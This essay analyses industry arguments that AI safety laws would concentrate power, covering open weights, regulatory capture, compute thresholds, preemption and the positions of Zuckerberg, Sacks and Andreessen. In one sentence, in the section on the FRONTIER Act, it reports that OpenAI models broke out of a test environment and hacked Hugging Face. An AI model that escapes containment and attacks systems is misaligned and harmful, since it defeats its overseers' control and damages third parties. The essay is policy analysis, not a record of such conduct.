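# Openness and anti-monopoly arguments in industry opposition to AI safety regulation

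## The laws in dispute and two meanings of concentration

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and in Congress have proposed safety laws for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and much of the technology industry has fought them. One of its main arguments is that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies and the officials who supervise them. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker described the choice as one between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called that a "false choice" in a post on X and argued that fair institutions can themselves spread power. Two days later David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV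 for AI’*.

An anti-concentration argument is the claim that a policy is bad because it would leave AI, or the power AI gives, in too few hands. Some AI safety researchers also fear concentrated power, at least as much as the investors do, and want binding rules on the largest developers partly for that reason. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps on its own servers, and the chip maker Nvidia, which champions openly published models, sells the hardware that runs them.

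### Frontier models and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use substitutes such as the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training, or the developer's revenue. A law's coverage threshold is the level below which it does not apply to a developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, starts with computation. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or single steps of arithmetic, counting any later substantial modification. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would need just under four months to reach that number. The threshold is easy to check, but it becomes a less accurate measure of capability over time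 because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People in this dispute often call these models "open source", although strict definitions of open source also require things such as the training code.

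Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies, see what people do with them, or stop people from training away the model's refusals. For the same reason, no company or government can easily cut off a user who already has a copy. A law can therefore affect open-weight models without mentioning them. For example, a duty to prevent later misuse is much harder to meet for a company that has released its weights than for one that can patch its model overnight.

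This is why people argue over the word "ban". In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others signed a public letter in favour of open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them, but Anthropic did not, which led Sacks and others to accuse it of presenting its business model as safety. Amodei answered that he did not want a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He asked for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion piece, lists "open-source restrictions" as the first pillar of his programme, because he also wants the federal government to be able to block models that fail. Both descriptions are accurate, since a test that models can fail restricts them but falls well short of a ban.

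### The measures

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, so the states have acted first, and much of the dispute has been about whether the federal government should stop them. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, either replacing them with a federal standard or leaving no standard in their place.

| Date | Measure | What it does or would have done | Status in early December 2026 |
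|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Would have required safety plans and a shutdown capability for the costliest models | Dead: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| July 2025 | Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years | Dead: the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from a budget bill |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
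| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Places similar duties on large developers | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| December 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court | Signed; voids no state law by itself |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's proposal | Would require tests before release and let the government block models that fail | Not law; a draft bill leaked in October |
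| July 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Would set national audit, reporting and emergency rules and displace parallel state rules | Pending in the House |

The 2025 moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act would instead impose federal duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reports, and forbid states to add their own on those subjects. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office names the California and New York statutes and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, as targets of the preemption clause.

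The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with the state laws in June. Six House members from both parties introduced the narrower version on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six, then pressed for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*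 (2026).

Companies disagree about preemption more than about most issues. In *分散还是集中？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that most large technology and hardware firms lobby for a light, uniform federal framework. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed that several big states pass near-identical laws and that Congress then adopt the result. Anthropic says federal law should displace state law only if it is at least as strong, but its own leaked draft fits poorly with that position. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who generally favours safety regulation, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz thought the draft would preempt so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

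### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The charge against Anthropic, and against safety laws generally, is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own benefit. According to 高, Sacks takes the idea from the economist George Stigler. An industry has a concentrated interest in the rules and has the money to pursue it, while the public's interest is spread across many people and nobody organises it. As Kahn explains Sacks's argument, Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can easily meet and that start-ups and open-source developers cannot.

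The Washington Examiner compares the AI case to a hypothetical one in which the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generic ever reaches a pharmacy. This example of regulatory capture fits AI only loosely, because the brand-name companies never go through the process they designed, whereas a frontier lab that asks for tests of frontier models must put its own models through them. The charge against the lab therefore also requires that the same cost hurt its rivals more. This can happen, since a compliance department takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, but only if the law covers small companies.

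Even where large firms find compliance easier, that is weak evidence of capture. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably cope with regulation better than single owners, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Stigler's idea also applies more broadly than Sacks uses it. An industry that spends heavily to keep rules weak, or to have Congress override state laws without replacing them, may also be shaping regulation for its own benefit.

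Another economist, Bruce Yandle, gave the best-known account of how people acting on principle and people seeking profit come to support the same rule. He published it in the magazine *Regulation* in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was the Sunday closing law, common in the American South, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists supported such laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might never have been enough to get a law passed, but the Baptists gave legislators a reason they could repeat in public.

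The two groups in Yandle's story need never meet, but in Arkansas they worked together. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, a study in the journal *Public Choice*, used mandatory disclosure reports from county elections on legalising alcohol to document coalitions of churches and liquor stores. The stores were often in neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal, so they gained customers when the county next door stayed dry. The stores provided most of the money, though the churches sometimes gave money too and helped in other ways.

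Yandle's model explains how a coalition can form and why it may last, but it doesn't establish whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law might have reduced drunkenness or done nothing, and the bootlegger's profits don't show which.

Both sides of the dispute over AI safety laws can be described equally well as alliances of Baptists, who act on principle, and bootleggers, who stand to profit. Among supporters, the Baptists are safety researchers and the bootleggers are the big labs. Among opponents, academic developers and anti-monopoly campaigners have principled objections to some of the same bills, while investors in AI start-ups and companies that sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model have a financial interest. A safety researcher who worries about concentrated power therefore faces what can be called coalition risk, the risk that one group's argument strengthens a political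 alliance whose aims that group rejects. A lobbyist can quote the researcher's warning that AI companies are too powerful and leave out the binding rules the researcher wanted as the remedy.

### Concentrated markets and concentrated political power

"Concentration" has two meanings in this dispute. Market concentration means that a few companies hold most of the sales, computing power or customers in an industry. Competition authorities' standard measure of it is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. Twenty equal companies score 500 and four equal companies score 2,500, and US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Political power concentration means that a few people can direct a country's decisions or force without effective checks. Market shares do not measure this, because it depends on whether a court, a legislature, the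 voters, or the officials and soldiers who would carry out an order can stop those people.

A company can be very strong in its market and still have to obey the government. According to Fortune (2026), a handful of labs in the United States and China dominate AI development. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May 2026, is one of them. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic could not veto the decision. The British government has since begun to assess how losing access to such models would harm the country, and Kahn says the June restriction helped to prompt this review. The two kinds of concentration can therefore reinforce each other. When only a few companies supply something, a government that controls those companies has power over everyone who depends on their products.

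Political power can also concentrate while markets open up. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, with the army's support, dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution. His government was also selling off state companies and exposing the economy to foreign competition. Fujimori needed soldiers, and a monopoly could not have replaced them. Some researchers worry about an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the human cooperation a coup normally needs. The plotters could buy their AI systems in a competitive market.

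Money is the most obvious way one kind of concentration could lead to the other. Fortune reports that in a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring, and said that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The warning is plausible, and it comes from someone whose company is producing fortunes of the kind he describes. But it is a causal claim, so it needs evidence of how the money affects political decisions.

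Much of the argument moves from market power to political power without acknowledging the shift. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, starts from an episode in which Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed itself after researchers objected. He goes on to describe a company that sees itself as "governor" of the technology, and then invokes democracy's distrust of concentrated power. But a customer wronged by one seller can go to another, if there is one, so the step from seller to governor would be easier to accept with evidence that people had nowhere else to go. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, groups the US government with Anthropic because both had just shown that they could control access to AI. A rival product can help users avoid Anthropic's restrictions,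 but it is little help against a government that can send the same order to the rival.

Preemption, too, may reduce concentration in one sense while increasing it in the other. One national rulebook may be cheaper for a small company to follow than fifty state ones, which would help competition. But it moves authority from many legislatures to one, and some of the companies that warn against centralised control of AI are asking for this change.

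Amodei's defence deals mainly with market power and says too little about government power. His main evidence that Anthropic's proposals do not concentrate power is that they slow the leading labs and exempt or favour smaller competitors. But the June proposal would also let federal officials block a model, and exempting small companies would not limit that power. His point about fair institutions does address government power, but only in general terms, and the protection would have to come from the details of a statute. The FRONTIER Act contains a comparable emergency power and sets some limits on it. The Secretary of Commerce would have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order would lapse after 90 days without a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge the order in federal court.

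## The case made by firms and investors

Limits of that kind would not satisfy most investors who oppose AI safety laws. Their oldest objection is that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on small companies and so protect incumbents, the companies already at the top of the market. A newer objection is that powerful AI is safest when everyone has it, so a law that slows its spread makes people less safe. Investors and executives often make both arguments together, but a person could accept either one and reject the other.

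### The incumbent-protection argument

Its supporters reason as follows:

1. A safety law imposes fixed costs. A developer must pay for lawyers, written safety plans and outside audits whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand.
2. The largest labs can absorb these costs, while a start-up must take the money from research or stay out of the market.
3. Developers of open models face a further obstacle, because some duties, such as shutting a model down, require control that they gave up when they published the weights.
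4. Start-ups and open developers are the main competitive threat to the largest labs.
5. Therefore safety laws reduce competition, whatever their purpose.

Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That would be 0.02% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million. The start-up can face this disadvantage without anyone acting in bad faith, but only if the law applies to it. If it is exempt, it pays nothing and gains a small advantage over the lab, which is why so much of the argument since 2023 has been about coverage thresholds.

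Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2023. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added, according to Fortune (2023), "We still need them to comply with things." Bill Gurley, another prominent investor, warned of regulatory capture the same year.

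Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the bootleggers and Baptists comparison to AI, using Prohibition as the example instead of Yandle's Sunday closing laws. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source developers could not challenge. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right, because the bootleggers are cynical and the Baptists are naive. This part of his case therefore doesn't depend on his dismissal of the idea that AI might kill everyone. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that he had repeated the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his firm.

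Andreessen's evidence that regulation concentrates an industry is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, and the same banks are now much larger. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law passed, and Andreessen does not estimate how large they would have become without it. The example is good evidence that a law can fail to reduce concentration, but his argument about AI depends on the law having caused the concentration, and the example is much weaker evidence for that.

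Andreessen wanted to let large AI companies build as quickly as they can, provided that the government does not shield them from competition. Start-ups would get neither obstacles nor help, and open-source AI would face no regulatory barriers. This policy was not anti-monopoly in the usual sense, because he would not mind if the largest companies won in an open market, where he thinks challengers keep them at their best. To deal with misuse, he relies on existing law, which already forbids hacking, theft and making bioweapons, and on governments and companies using AI for defence.

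In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz began to champion what it calls "little tech", meaning start-ups. On 29 April the Department of Homeland Security announced a board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. The firm objected in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that none of the 22 members represented a start-up. In the firm's account of regulatory capture, a large company can praise open models in public and profit from other people's improvements to them, because it knows that regulation will begin to apply once an open model becomes good enough to compete. In July, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups.

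The op-ed cites Linux, the open-source operating system, as a historical precedent. When Microsoft dominated the operating system market, its executives questioned the security of open-source software, and Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, called Linux "a cancer". The warnings suited Microsoft's interests, and Linux went on to run much of the internet. This is a fair reason to distrust an incumbent's warnings about a free rival, but AI models pose a different security problem. Linux users want flaws repaired because the flaws endanger them, whereas someone using a model to attack other people has no reason to install a fix.

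### The letter against SB 1047

The firm, usually known as a16z, applied the argument to California's SB 1047 in August 2024, when the bill was close to passing the legislature. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a16z (2024) said a developer would have to write a safety protocol, review it every year, hire an outside auditor and certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury. It argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, whereas start-ups would have to pay outside counsel, and even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on computing. It also objected to the penalties of 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. But the penalties would have been larger for larger models, so they support the argument less well than the paperwork does.

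The letter's main complaint about the bill's treatment of open models concerned control. SB 1047 required developers to be able to fully shut down a covered model. Wiener had said that this applied only to models within the developer's control, but the firm read the text as exempting only modified copies that had left the developer's hands, not the original model. On that reading, a company that published its weights could not comply. The letter also warned that start-ups could lose a model they had built their products on if the state's attorney general obtained a shutdown order. A law can therefore harm small companies it does not regulate by changing what their suppliers are willing to release.

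The letter is less convincing about who would have been covered. SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The firm replied that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than that on training, citing several of its own companies that had raised well over $100 million for the purpose. But a company can raise that sum to train a series of models without spending $100 million on any one of them. The firm also pointed to a lower threshold, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and counted at least three existing models above it: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from a small company. The clause that the letter quoted also applied this threshold to fine-tuning, or further training, a model that the bill already covered, and the developers of all three had trained them from scratch.

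A better point was that a fixed threshold covers more companies every year. The letter cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If its training runs grew at that rate, a start-up whose largest run was one-seventeenth of the threshold would reach it in two years. SB 1047 would have let a new state office revise the thresholds from 2027, but a16z complained that the bill did not require the office to protect start-ups when it did so.

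Thresholds may also affect companies below them. On a Lawfare podcast, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that a start-up might limit its growth to avoid suddenly facing heavy duties. This incentive exists if the duties begin all at once, and legislators could weaken it by phasing them in.

David Sacks revived the threshold argument in October 2026 against Anthropic's leaked draft bill. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But the draft counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and he predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. By a16z's own count, three models had already passed three times that threshold by the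 middle of 2024, so it is well below the 2026 frontier. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. How many start-ups a bill covers also depends on any revenue or spending test alongside its compute threshold. Sacks's complaint is still narrower than Andreessen's, because objecting to where the threshold is set means accepting that there could be one.

Perault also takes a more moderate position than Andreessen did in 2023. Interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he said that he opposed rules whose costs, particularly to start-ups, exceed their benefits, but was not seeking total deregulation. Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Perault argued that the firm has a financial reason to care about harm, because its funds last ten years and a boom followed by a crash, after AI had injured many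 people, would ruin their returns. This argument is persuasive for frequent, visible harms but less so for a rare catastrophe, because an investor can lose only the money it put in and other people would bear the rest of the damage.

### Effects and motives

Accusing a company of supporting safety laws in order to reduce competition requires evidence about its motives, not just about the laws' effects. In its letter to Wiener, the firm kept the two apart. It began by granting that he meant to protect Californians, then argued that his bill would do damage anyway. The Wall Street Journal op-ed had gone further and alleged that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open source and deter start-ups. Its evidence was circumstantial, chiefly the composition of the federal board and statements by executives who favoured stronger safeguards, but executives who sincerely feared the technology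 would have said much the same.

Andreessen wrote in an essay that it is not enough to impugn people's motives and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits, but a few pages later he described AI safety experts as people "paid to be doomers". The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated the essay and pointed out that Andreessen never examines his own motives, though he earns more the better AI does. The same objection applies to his firm, which told Wiener that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Those investments don't make the firm's estimate of compliance costs wrong, but they are as much a reason to discount its reassurances as a researcher's salary is to discount a warning.

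Sacks made the best-known accusation about motives in October 2025, when he was the White House's "AI czar". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). California had enacted SB 53 about two weeks earlier. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

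Sacks's post claimed that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it does so to hobble competitors, and that state laws harm start-ups. Only the third claim is about effects, and it could be true even if Clark was sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of judging corporate claims and concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but thought the company's mission hypocritical, because the company keeps building the technology and benefits from presenting safety as a solvable problem.

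By March 2026 Sacks had allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than from a wish to exclude competitors. He said so on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He objected to the policy in either case, saying that Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime" in which companies have to ask Washington before they release a model or sell advanced chips anywhere in the world. This is a better argument than the one he made in October, because readers can assess it without knowing Amodei's motives.

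Some critics of the rules would profit if the rules had the effect Sacks fears. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is an investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 he warned that the regulations Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly, a market dominated by a few companies, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He also praised Anthropic's performance and said he was still proud to back it. An Anthropic shareholder would gain from an oligopoly that included Anthropic, so the warning goes against his interest in that investment, but he also invests in younger companies that would lose from an oligopoly.

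### The balance-of-power argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave the fullest statement of the case for wide distribution on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes about superintelligence, by which he means AI that is more capable than humans. His reasoning can be set out like this:

1. People want different things, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone's interests, however carefully its makers designed it.
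2. A person, company or government that alone possessed such a system could dominate everyone else.
3. When everyone has one, people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy.
4. Rules that delay releases or restrict open models keep the best systems in a few hands.
5. Therefore wide distribution is itself a safeguard, and such rules make people less safe.

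Andreessen had already proposed using AI for defence, but mostly against crime. Zuckerberg argues that safety in general rests on a balance of power among those who have AI. He rejects the hope of perfecting one benevolent system and thinks people who want to keep AI restricted are asking the public to trust an absolute power. He argues that the most dangerous course would be for a leading lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, whatever safety reasons it gave, because no other system could then check it.

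Zuckerberg supports the argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when the law and the facts were against him. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the richer side can often afford better representation. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, he could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same system, defenders would use it to find and repair weaknesses first. Finally, a business that alone had superintelligence would defeat all its competitors, whereas the economy would become more dynamic if every business had it.

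The courtroom example depends on a judge who belongs to neither side and whose ruling the loser must obey, and giving both sides equally good lawyers does not supply one. The example also assumes that the two sides get equal help, which Meta's plan would not provide. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which others can pay for more computing power. A company that can buy a thousand times as much legal research as its opponent would still have an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it has now.

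Cybersecurity is a better case for Zuckerberg. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, so one defender's discovery can help millions of others. Zuckerberg points out that open-source systems have often proved more secure because more people can inspect them, and that companies dealing with recent break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, used open models to patch their weaknesses. But he also says that defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, and he expects them to have more computing power and in some cases more advanced models. That requires somebody, presumably the government, to stay ahead of the attackers.

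Zuckerberg is most cautious about biology. He writes that history gives little guidance on how likely AI-assisted biological attacks are, and that the problem calls for "additional humility". He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because hacking is more profitable. He would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but for now he wants controls on the physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. This approach differs from the one for software because a defender can copy a patch in seconds but has to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. Controls on materials are also a form of regulation, though they fall on laboratories and suppliers instead of AI developers.

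### What Zuckerberg asks for

His policy requests follow from this view, some more closely than others. He opposes any general delay in releasing American models, because even a month could give foreign competitors the lead. He also opposes restrictions on open models, including foreign ones, because losing access to the best of them would leave people with worse AI and concentrate the technology. He wants the law to protect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

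Instead of a review before release, Zuckerberg proposes that leading labs lend the government technical staff and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training. Officials could then use the unfinished model to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the final version. The government would know about a coming model but gain no power to block its release, which appeals to people who fear government officials more than AI models. But if the checkpoint revealed a danger that could not be repaired in time, the government would have no formal way to respond.

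Zuckerberg accepts that taking longer to reduce a new risk may be safer when American labs are more than a few months ahead, and he would leave this to cooperation between labs and government. He objects to a fixed process and timetable for every model. His approach therefore differs from an approval system partly because the developer would make the final decision on a delay.

Two of Zuckerberg's positions fit poorly with the principle of spreading AI widely. He supports continued export controls on advanced chips, which deliberately keep computing power from China, and he accepts that the US government may need exclusive use of the most advanced systems for a time. The arguments for both support an American lead, which is different from a balance of power. Someone in a country without access to the chips might reasonably say that his balance favours Americans.

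Meta's commercial interest is plain. Zuckerberg writes that the future will be better for individuals if Meta leads than if labs that sell to companies and governments do. A company that trails its rivals benefits from being free to distil their models, and one that sells to the general public benefits if regulators treat mass distribution as a safety measure. His essay also uses "distribution" both for releasing model weights, which people can download and keep, and for offering agents through an app, which people can use only as long as Meta provides them. When Zuckerberg published the essay, Meta was promising only to "resume releasing some open source models soon".

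Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them, because Mark Zuckerberg thinks no one, including himself, should decide alone. This does limit a chief executive's day-to-day authority, and other labs could copy it. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors, so the board can restrain him only as long as he allows it.

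### The dispute of August 2026

Within a week, Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, criticized Amodei personally on *All-In*. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had suggested Anthropic might one day be the only private company left, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who gets access to very powerful AI, and Sacks called it hubristic, as Kahn reported.

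Anthropic denies that Amodei made the remark, and Sasha de Marigny, its chief brand and communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then pointed out that Amodei's long post had not directly addressed it. Baker's evidence is second-hand and his sources are anonymous, while de Marigny's job is to defend the company, so an outsider has no good way to tell whether Amodei said it. The answer matters little, because even if he did, predicting that one company might outgrow all others is different from planning to bring that about by regulation.

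In February 2026, according to Fortune, Amodei described himself as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI companies, almost by accident. In the August post he agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes an enormous amount of computing power. He thought this tendency was very different from a world with only one or a few companies, and said that open models help only partly because they also need computing power.

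Baker and Sacks blame government for the concentration they fear most, while Amodei attributes concentration to the cost of computing. If Amodei is right, blocking a safety law would leave most of the concentration in place. Sacks said that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, and warned that an AI regulatory agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval while China accepted no such constraint.

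Sacks had been making the point about China since July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. In blind tests of website coding, users preferred it to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a broader ranking of text models it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Moonshot also said it would publish the weights. Sacks responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for officials to approve models before release, and said this was how a country loses the AI race. Anthropic had proposed its own system for blocking unsafe models five weeks earlier.

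Kimi K3 supports the claim that delay is risky, since a competitor so close behind could take the lead during a long review. It is also evidence that American rules alone cannot keep a dangerous capability from spreading, because American regulators cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing its model. But the release weakens the charge of regulatory capture. If anyone can download a Chinese model that competes with the best American ones, a law that burdens American labs gives Anthropic little protection from competition and may drive its customers away. It would protect Anthropic only if Congress also kept foreign models out, or if the law hurt American start-ups far more than it hurt Anthropic.

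In September Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was the responsibility of developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In his view, a lab that thought it was moving too fast should slow down without asking the government for anything in return. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reported that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the industry. This would make a company pay for the damage its defective product causes. Constantin noted that the European Union had already chosen this approach, with strict rules that begin on 9 December 2026.

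Liability fits fairly well with the argument that safety regulation protects incumbents, since a small company whose product hurts nobody pays little beyond insurance. It works badly for a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Opponents of safety laws also disagree about liability. One of a16z's main complaints against SB 1047 was that it would create new civil liability for developers.

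### What would have to be true

The incumbent-protection argument succeeds against a particular law only if the law reaches start-ups or open developers, directly or through the models they depend on, and its costs are large compared with what those companies spend. A high threshold makes the second condition hard to meet. For a company that spends $100 million to train one model, the hypothetical $2 million compliance bill above would equal 2% of that sum, and a $100 million threshold exempts the companies that the bill would ruin. The objection about control, however, applies to developers of any size or wealth if they cannot legally release a model's weights because they could no longer shut the model down.

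The excluded companies must also be ones that would otherwise have challenged the leaders. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Perault for The Cognitive Revolution, thought this point explained much of their disagreement. If progress at the frontier requires so much computing power that only a few giant companies can pay for it, safety rules for frontier models remove little competition that would have existed without them. If a start-up could reach the frontier cheaply, the rules might remove a great deal. Finally, by Perault's own standard, the lost competition must do more harm than the law prevents, so a law could be justified even if its fixed costs are unfair to small companies.

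The balance-of-power argument depends much less on the cost of compliance. It holds only if people's AI systems are close enough in strength to restrain one another, so computing power as well as access must be widely spread. It also requires that nobody gain a decisive lead first, though Zuckerberg accepts that an AI able to improve itself might give someone one. Legal restrictions must be an important reason why few people control powerful AI, or removing them will not spread it very far. Finally, defence must keep up with attack in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. This is plausible for software. Zuckerberg would wait for evidence of harm in biology before changing course, but by then a developer could not recall the open weights it had already published.

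## Open-source researchers and anti-monopoly advocates

Three years before Zuckerberg published his essay, researchers who build and share open models were arguing that controls on AI could concentrate power. Anti-monopoly advocates, who want the law to restrain dominant companies, were also warning that a few firms would control AI. Both groups use much of the same language as the investors. But open-source researchers mainly object to restrictions on who may have a model, while anti-monopoly advocates mainly object to the power of the companies that own the chips and data centres, and want those companies regulated more.

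### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is the most detailed early version of the open-source case. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which does AI research and teaches people to build models. He began the essay as a critical review of a white paper on frontier AI regulation, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI and Google. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with a regulator to enforce them and possibly a licensing system.

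Howard considers two futures. If AI stops improving before it becomes very dangerous, he thinks such rules would be unnecessary and might cause some regulatory capture, which society could live with. His main argument is about the future the white paper warns about, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

He starts from the fact that people can use a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, for almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. If a regulator demands that guarantee, a developer can come close to it only by keeping the model private and selling a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's own staff would still have the full model and could retrain it for new tasks, study how it works inside and use it to build a better successor. Their customers could do none of this. This advantage would matter more as AI became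 more powerful.

Howard then argues that people who want money or power could still get the best models. Large companies and governments could train their own, at a cost he put at about $100 million. Others could bribe or blackmail a lab's employee for a copy, since a model costs almost nothing to duplicate. Ambitious people could also seek senior jobs at the labs or at the agency that licensed them, and he thinks the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. The rules would therefore keep the best AI from ordinary people who obey the law, but not from the rich or the criminal. Howard fears that so large an imbalance would end in oppression or a violent struggle for control, the kind of catastrophe the rules were meant to prevent.

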